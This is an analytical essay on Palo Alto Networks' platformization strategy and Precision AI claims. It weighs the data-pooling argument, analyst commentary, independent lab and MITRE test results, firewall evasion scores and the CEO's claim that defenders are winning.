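Palo Alto Networks calls its sales strategy platformization, which means persuading customers to replace many vendors' tools with its own connected set. In September 2026 Arora called this "the only viable strategy for real-time defense". By then his argument had three steps, each of which needs its own support: more data helps, the data must be in one place, and one vendor should supply the tools.

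The case for more data is strong up to a point. On the invented network described earlier, a single detector caught nearly all of the 10 attacks but raised about 1,000 false alarms. A second, equally good detector could use different records, and the system could raise an alarm only when both agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two would on average catch 9.8 of the 10 attacks and raise one false alarm, which would increase precision from 1% to about 91%.

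In practice, the mistakes are often related. An employee on a business trip may innocently log in from a strange place, at a strange hour and on a new laptop. If 100 harmless events fool both detectors, precision is only about 9%. That is still a big improvement and the best argument for joining records.

The same arithmetic explains why the returns diminish. In the ideal case, a second source of records removes 999 false alarms. A third can then remove only the one that is left, and adding it means missing slightly more attacks. A new source helps most when it covers something the others don't cover at all, such as a cloud system that nobody was monitoring. Another few petabytes from systems already well covered will add much less.

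Arora also blurs the difference between having more data about one company and having data from more companies. "Every new sensor makes our entire platform more intelligent," he said in June. That is plausible for malicious web pages, because Palo Alto Networks can block a page for every customer once it has attacked one. But Zuk said in 2024 that XSIAM's models of normal behaviour train on each customer's data separately. Unless that has changed, sensors in another company's factory do little to improve a bank's model of its own normal behaviour.

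Palo Alto Networks also has a financial interest in calling security a data problem, because it prices XSIAM by the amount of data the product analyses. Zuk said that XSIAM collects at least ten times as much data as a typical SIEM and that the company tries to keep the price in the same range. A customer who sends more data will still generally pay more.

Keeping security data in one place makes it easier to block an attack in progress. Software has to compare a login with a file transfer within seconds, which is hard if it must first query several stores. Arora dismissed "reactive solutions across multiple data lakes" in November for roughly this reason. But a company can keep its data in one place without buying all its security products from one vendor. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and others launched in 2022, is a common format for records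 from different vendors. Cribl, one of Palo Alto Networks' partners, sells software that routes records from almost any source to almost any store. However, somebody has to repair the connections when a vendor changes its product, and translating records into a common format can lose detail.

XSIAM depends on records from other companies' products. Zuk said in 2024 that Palo Alto Networks did not make tools for managing identities and logins, although stolen identities play a part in most of the intrusions its researchers investigate. XSIAM could get records of those logins only from other vendors' products. Palo Alto Networks has since filled this gap by buying CyberArk for $25 billion, but no vendor makes every system that a large company runs. If Arora is right that defenders need logs from all of those systems, his products need good connections to other vendors' products.

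A single vendor does offer other advantages. Its sensors can block an attack as well as record it, its tools can share one set of rules, and customers have fewer products to maintain. Dipak Golechha, the chief financial officer, said in November that some customers who might have used two firewall vendors were choosing one because it made patching easier. That is a sensible reason, since AI is finding flaws faster than companies can fix them.

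But a customer with one supplier has a single point of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a rival security company, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Arora told Sequoia that his company would lose its "license to operate" if a change brought down 70,000 customers' systems. A single vendor's tools may also share a blind spot that a competitor's product would cover.

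Leaving is difficult as well. Arora described platformization deals in June as "deep architectural commitments". A year after signing one, customers spend on average over 20% more with the company, counting those who cut back or leave. They could be delighted, need more protection, or find that switching has become too expensive, and the figure doesn't show which.

Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, heard an even bolder version in New York in March 2025, when company executives spoke of "the end of best of breed", where "best of breed" means buying the best separate product for each job. In *At Ignite OnTour, Palo Alto Networks Makes Its Case for Platformization*, Montenegro (2025) thought that a platform could improve security but that results would vary between organisations. He asked whether more specialised vendors would respond with closer partnerships,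 and pointed out that Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Cisco and several others were offering buyers much the same thing. Arora therefore still has to show that his platform is the best one, even if platforms are the future.

Arora thinks that start-ups will struggle to compete because they can't easily get the data. A start-up that wants to sell an AI analyst must either install its own sensors, even though the customer already has another vendor's, or ask for all the customer's records. Arora imagined the customer's reply: "Wait a minute, you want all my data? Who are you again?" This explains well why start-ups find it hard to sell, but it isn't evidence that established vendors detect more attacks. Common data formats would also weaken the obstacle, since customers could give a start-up access to records they already hold and withdraw that access later.

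Arora acknowledged his commercial interest in this argument, joking that "we can always sell our book" before recommending XSIAM. He also said that Palo Alto Networks, which had made 19 acquisitions by early 2025, bought small teams when they were beating it with far fewer resources. Not all of these teams made detection software, but they had built products that Palo Alto Networks wanted and lacked despite all its data.

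## Did outside analysts find more than marketing?

When Palo Alto Networks launched Precision AI in May 2024, Arora promised a new kind of security "where the defender is ahead of the adversary", perhaps for the first time. The company published the promise in its press release but did not explain how to tell whether it had been kept.

In June 2024 the company announced a series of film-style commercials starring Keanu Reeves and directed by David Leitch. They feature J, a security chief who struggles with more than 32 separate products until he discovers Precision AI. In *Precision AI*, the company's post about the campaign, Unnikrishnan (2024) complains about AI hype and soon afterward calls Precision AI "the ultimate solution". J's main problem is having too many vendors, so the campaign promotes platformization at least as much as AI.

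### What the analysts had to go on

The launch press release quoted one outside analyst, Frank Dickson of the market research firm IDC, who said that AI's output depends on the volume and quality of the data it receives. This supports Arora's argument about data, but Dickson did not assess the product, and companies choose the quotations in their own press releases.

Chris Hughes, who runs the security firm Aquia, gave a more independent view on 20 May 2024 in *Palo Alto’s Precision AI Provides Catalyst for Next-Gen Cyber Defense*. Hughes (2024) thought the company's billing of Precision AI as the future of cybersecurity "may seem hyperbolic", but added that such a powerful and widely trusted company might be able to deliver. He also liked the three copilots, since most vendors were releasing only one. Hughes did not report trying them, so his optimism rested largely on the company's reputation.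 He was writing for Cloud Wars, a site that also sells marketing services.

The research firm Techaisle was more enthusiastic about the AI products that followed, apparently in spring 2025. Its paper *Palo Alto Networks* calls Palo Alto's AI-powered browser and new XSIAM features "significant leaps forward". It lists what each feature is supposed to do but reports no tests and mentions no drawbacks.

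Futurum Group's 2026 articles *Can Palo Alto Networks Redefine Trust Security Before AI Threats Outpace Defenses?* and *Will Palo Alto Networks’ Agentic AI Security Push Force a Market Realignment?* both carry a notice that a language model wrote them and no editor reviewed them, so neither is an analyst's verdict. Futurum also discloses that it does or has done work for many technology companies, including some it discusses.

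The articles do cite a useful Futurum survey of 1,008 security decision-makers. Of these, 43.0% planned to add vendors and 34.6% planned to consolidate, which is awkward for Palo Alto Networks, since it calls platformization the only viable strategy. In the same survey, 62.1% agreed that AI-powered defences are now necessary. That shows how widely buyers accept Arora's argument, but they could accept it without knowing whether the products work.

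Gartner, another research firm, named Palo Alto Networks a "Leader" in protecting computers in a 2023 ranking, before the Precision AI brand existed. Forrester's analysts have been more critical, but their criticism is of how security companies advertise their test results, not of Precision AI itself.

### High scores for Cortex XDR

Independent laboratories have tested Cortex XDR, the company's software for detecting and stopping attacks on laptops and servers. In August 2026 the British firm SE Labs attacked computers running it as ransomware groups do, starting with phishing emails and following each attack through. The firm's *Security Evaluation Test Report Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR* (2026) describes the method, which also used legitimate files to check for false alarms. Its *Advanced Security Factsheet (ransomware)* (2026) lists scores of 100% for detection, protection and handling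 of legitimate software.

It had also scored 100% in 2025, when a company executive told SE Labs that the result proved the effectiveness of its "AI-driven endpoint security". The result was good evidence that the whole product stopped those attacks, but it did not show which part did. Repeated scores of 100% also can't show whether the product is getting better.

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, came closer to testing XSIAM because it ran Cortex XDR Pro on the XSIAM platform. To pass, a product had to detect at least two-thirds of the attack steps and raise no more than two alerts during routine administrative work. The laboratory's *EDR Detection Validation Test 2025* (2025) certified the product and found that it handled the routine work correctly. But the laboratory publishes reports only on products that pass, so buyers can't see how many failed.

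In a separate AV-Comparatives test of prevention and response, Cortex XDR scored 99% on both. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR is the Only Endpoint Security Market Leader to Achieve 99%* (2025) calls this result unique among "market leaders". But CybersecAsia's *AV-Comparatives publishes 2025 Endpoint Prevention Response EPR Test* reports that ten vendors earned the certification, including CrowdStrike, Check Point and Fortinet, and only two failed. Palo Alto Networks also entered its cheapest licence, which concentrates on prevention. The result is therefore good news for customers on a budget, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of pooling data in XSIAM.

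### The test the company left

The best-known tests of this kind come from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its testers imitate real hacking groups and record what each product detects. In 2024 they imitated two ransomware groups and North Korean hackers.

Cortex XDR detected every attack step in MITRE's 2024 evaluation and identified the technique each time, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Delivers Unmatched 100% Detection in MITRE Evals 2024* (2024). In the blocking test, it stopped eight of ten attack steps without blocking anything harmless. The company disputes both misses, saying that Cortex XDR cut off one attack before the step MITRE was scoring and immediately reversed the file encryption in the other.

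These are strong results, and the company says two-thirds of the vendors detected fewer than half the steps. But Viscusi reported in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that its rival SentinelOne also advertised detecting 100% of 80 simulated attacks. Allie Mellen, a principal analyst at Forrester, told readers to distrust all such claims. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that a vendor that boasts of 100% is probably showing only the flattering results, using settings too sensitive for normal work, or treating the exercise as a competition. Palo Alto Networks says it made no configuration changes, which rules out adjusting the product midway but not starting with unusually sensitive settings.

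A product can also detect everything by raising far too many alerts. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* found that one vendor in the 2024 round raised over a million alerts for three scenarios. The number of serious alerts ranged from fewer than ten to more than 5,000 per vendor. Forrester did not name the vendors, and Palo Alto Networks did not give its own alert count in the post about its score.

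On 12 September 2025, Palo Alto Networks withdrew from that year's MITRE round. Its statement said it wanted to concentrate its engineers on "critical platform innovations" and pointed to its results from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives. The company also claimed 100% technique-level detection in the past two MITRE rounds, although in a December 2024 post it had described that year's result as the first of its kind by any participant.

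Like Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and SentinelOne left MITRE's evaluations. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that taking part required a lot of staff time. He admitted that MITRE had let its planning forum with vendors lapse and might have made the new round too hard. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, a competitor that stayed in, said the tests had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity rather than better security. According to Techzine, the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025.

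Still, Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the MITRE round most relevant to Arora's case. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a more realistic network, with attacks that crossed identity systems, email and cloud services. XSIAM is designed to join records from such systems. Unmanaged devices were a blind spot for many participating vendors, and three vendors blocked harmless activity. MITRE dropped one scenario because malicious changes to an identity system were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work. The company's absence doesn't show how XSIAM would have done, but it leaves the data argument without the outside evidence this round could have supplied.

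### Getting past the firewall

The company's firewalls have a less consistent record. CyberRatings.org, a non-profit, publishes comparative tests that score each product on "security effectiveness". The scores below come from its *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Security Value Map* (2023), *CyberRatings.org Announces Enterprise Firewall Test Results* (covering 2024) and *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025).

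| Palo Alto Networks firewall test | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 79.15% | Neutral |
| 2024 | 96.36% | Recommended |
| 5 November 2025 | 46.37% | Caution |
| 25 November 2025, after a software fix | 96.07% | Recommended |

The third row shows why it would be rash to credit Precision AI with the improvement in the first two. In November 2025 the testers found that they could disguise attacks by changing how the traffic was packaged, and the firewall scored 0% for resisting this. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* reports that the tests used 3,326 exploits, 11,311 malware samples and 5,752 evasion techniques.

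The firewall scored 46% mainly because its resistance to evasion was 0%. Raising that to 100% added 49.7 points. It detected ordinary attacks well, but even a well-trained classifier can't recognise an attack that the firewall has failed to reassemble correctly. Palo Alto Networks repaired the fault with new firmware within three weeks, a quick response that the testers praised, though three rivals had scored above 99% without needing a repair.

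The company prefers to advertise a 2026 test of cloud firewalls by another laboratory, SecureIQLab. Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* compares the company's score of 99.07% with an average of 64.55%, under the slogan "vault vs. screen door". It also says the product blocked every advanced evasion technique in the test. The repair may therefore have lasted, although cloud firewalls are a different product from the one that failed.

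A more serious failure came just before the launch, in April 2024, when attackers exploited CVE-2024-3400, a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software. Another security firm, Volexity, discovered the attacks after noticing suspicious traffic from a customer's firewall. Palo Alto Networks warned its customers and began releasing fixes within days. Unit 42 published a brief on what the attackers did once inside, and updated it on 3 May. Palo Alto Networks' *Resource Center Press Release* page linked to that brief above the announcements of Precision AI.

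The episode shows that attackers can get in through a firewall, and that a detector inside it can't be relied on to stop them. Like the CrowdStrike outage, it also counts against relying on a single vendor. But it doesn't show that the company's AI is bad at recognising attacks on other systems, and it happened before the Precision AI brand existed. Volexity's discovery also fits Arora's view that defenders should look for unusual behaviour, including in equipment they trust.

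### What would a test of the AI look like?

Each of these tests scores a complete product that combines signatures, fixed rules, machine learning and ordinary engineering, so none of them isolates what the AI contributes.

A laboratory could measure the AI's contribution by testing the same firewall twice, once with the machine learning models on and once with them off. It would need attacks too new to appear on any list, plus a large set of harmless traffic. Comparing the two runs would show how the models change the number of attacks caught and the number of harmless events blocked. Customers can already choose whether to enable inline inspection, so the company could allow such a test without redesigning anything.

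The set of harmless traffic would have to be much larger. CyberRatings used 6,481 harmless samples in 2025, and Palo Alto Networks handled more than 99% of them correctly, which still allows up to 64 mistakes. On the invented network of a million events described earlier, a 1% error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* harmless samples, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

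3 ÷ 6,481 ≈ 0.046%

That could still mean about 460 false alarms on the invented network. To confirm the 0.01% false-alarm rate that malware detection often needs, the laboratory would have to run about 30,000 harmless samples without a false alarm. The real rate may be lower than such a test suggests if the testers choose harmless traffic that looks suspicious.

### Are the defenders winning?

By December 2026, Arora was making his case in the present tense. "I think the defenders are winning," he said on stage in San Francisco, adding that people "shouldn't be scared at all" about AI-powered hacking.

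Lichtenberg reports that Arora based his reasoning on hackers' motives. Hackers usually want a trophy or money, or want to shut something down for a hostile state. Arora said that "things go back to normal" in two of those three cases, and that only a state bent on chaos truly wants to harm its victims.

This argument is about how badly attacks end, and it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are winning. A hospital that pays a ransom may get back to normal within weeks, but the hacker still has the money and any stolen medical records. The Cairn campaign, which Arora himself cited on the same stage, succeeded against about half of its known targets.

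He also conceded that there were more attacks than ever. Lichtenberg cites Check Point, a rival security vendor, whose researchers counted an average of 2,803 attacks per organisation per week in September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier. These are mostly attempts, and AI makes failed attempts cheap, so the increase doesn't prove that defenders are losing. But it does raise the standard they have to meet. For the number of successful attacks merely to stay the same, the success rate would have to fall by about a third:

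1 − (1 ÷ 1.48) ≈ 32%

Arora did not claim such a fall or cite any success rates. A useful study would follow a representative group of organisations over several years, including many that don't buy from Palo Alto Networks. It would record how many suffered serious harm, what the harm cost, and how long intruders stayed after breaking in. Futurum's survey found that 82.3% of organisations had at least one significant incident in the past year, but one year of data can't show a trend.

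Even a good trend would not prove that AI caused it. Researchers would have to compare organisations that use machine-speed defences with organisations that have similar budgets and staff but don't use them.

### The trillion-dollar upgrade

Arora has estimated that about $1 trillion of the world's security infrastructure needs modernising. He told CNBC in September 2026 that "nothing that was deployed seven or 10 years ago" can handle AI at machine speed, according to OODA Loop's *Palo Alto CEO says $1 trillion of cybersecurity infrastructure isn’t ready*. At its latest quarterly rate of sales, Palo Alto Networks would need more than 70 years to bring in $1 trillion.

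He did not explain how he reached the figure. Its significance depends on whether it measures what customers originally paid or what replacements would cost, and on how much of the equipment they would have replaced anyway. A ten-year-old firewall is usually due for replacement with or without AI. Palo Alto Networks also says its products have included AI for more than a decade, so either "nothing" is an exaggeration or its early AI was inadequate.

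Palo Alto Networks has an obvious commercial interest in the argument. Arora told Garfinkle that companies used to treat a call about security rather like one from "the insurance guy", but that chief executives want to talk now that Mythos has given the industry what he called its best marketing moment. The company's revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $3.44 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, although some of that growth presumably came from buying CyberArk.

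Zhao Ying (赵颖) reported in *CEO称万亿“安全债”亟待偿还，Palo Alto业绩超预期*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the company's shares had nearly doubled in 2026 by early September. But investors were judging future sales, which can grow because customers are frightened as well as because products work. CNBC's Jim Cramer, who interviewed Arora about the $1 trillion, runs a charitable trust that owns shares in the company.

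None of this makes Arora wrong, and the NCSC agrees with him that AI has made attackers faster. His commercial interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the response times he has never defined, and for the choice of which test results to publicise. It also matters when the company assesses its own customers' defences. Zhao reports that it had discussed a new programme with about 2,000 companies, in which it uses advanced AI models to find weaknesses in their defences and then helps them modernise. A customer in that programme would benefit from a second opinion before buying the upgrade.

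### Competition from the AI laboratories

The AI laboratories whose models frighten Arora's customers also want to sell those customers protection. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions for people who defend computer systems. Investors had earlier feared that AI would make companies like Palo Alto Networks unnecessary. Arora joked in September that people had thought his company was dying nine months before, and that it would now share the feast with AI.

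Klarich, now chief product and technology officer, gave Garfinkle the company's reply: "I don't believe companies will trust the big AI labs to provide their cybersecurity." He may be right that a bank would hesitate to buy its defences from a company whose models also help attackers. But Palo Alto Networks relies on those models too, so buying from it doesn't let a customer who distrusts the labs avoid them entirely.

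A better reply is that a model alone isn't installed in a customer's network, where Palo Alto Networks already has sensors and firewalls. The laboratories' models are best at finding flaws in software, and they could threaten Arora's business if they become good enough to help developers remove most of those flaws before release. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Garfinkle that it would be hard to patch every bug on the internet, and that the world needs "a new model of cybersecurity".
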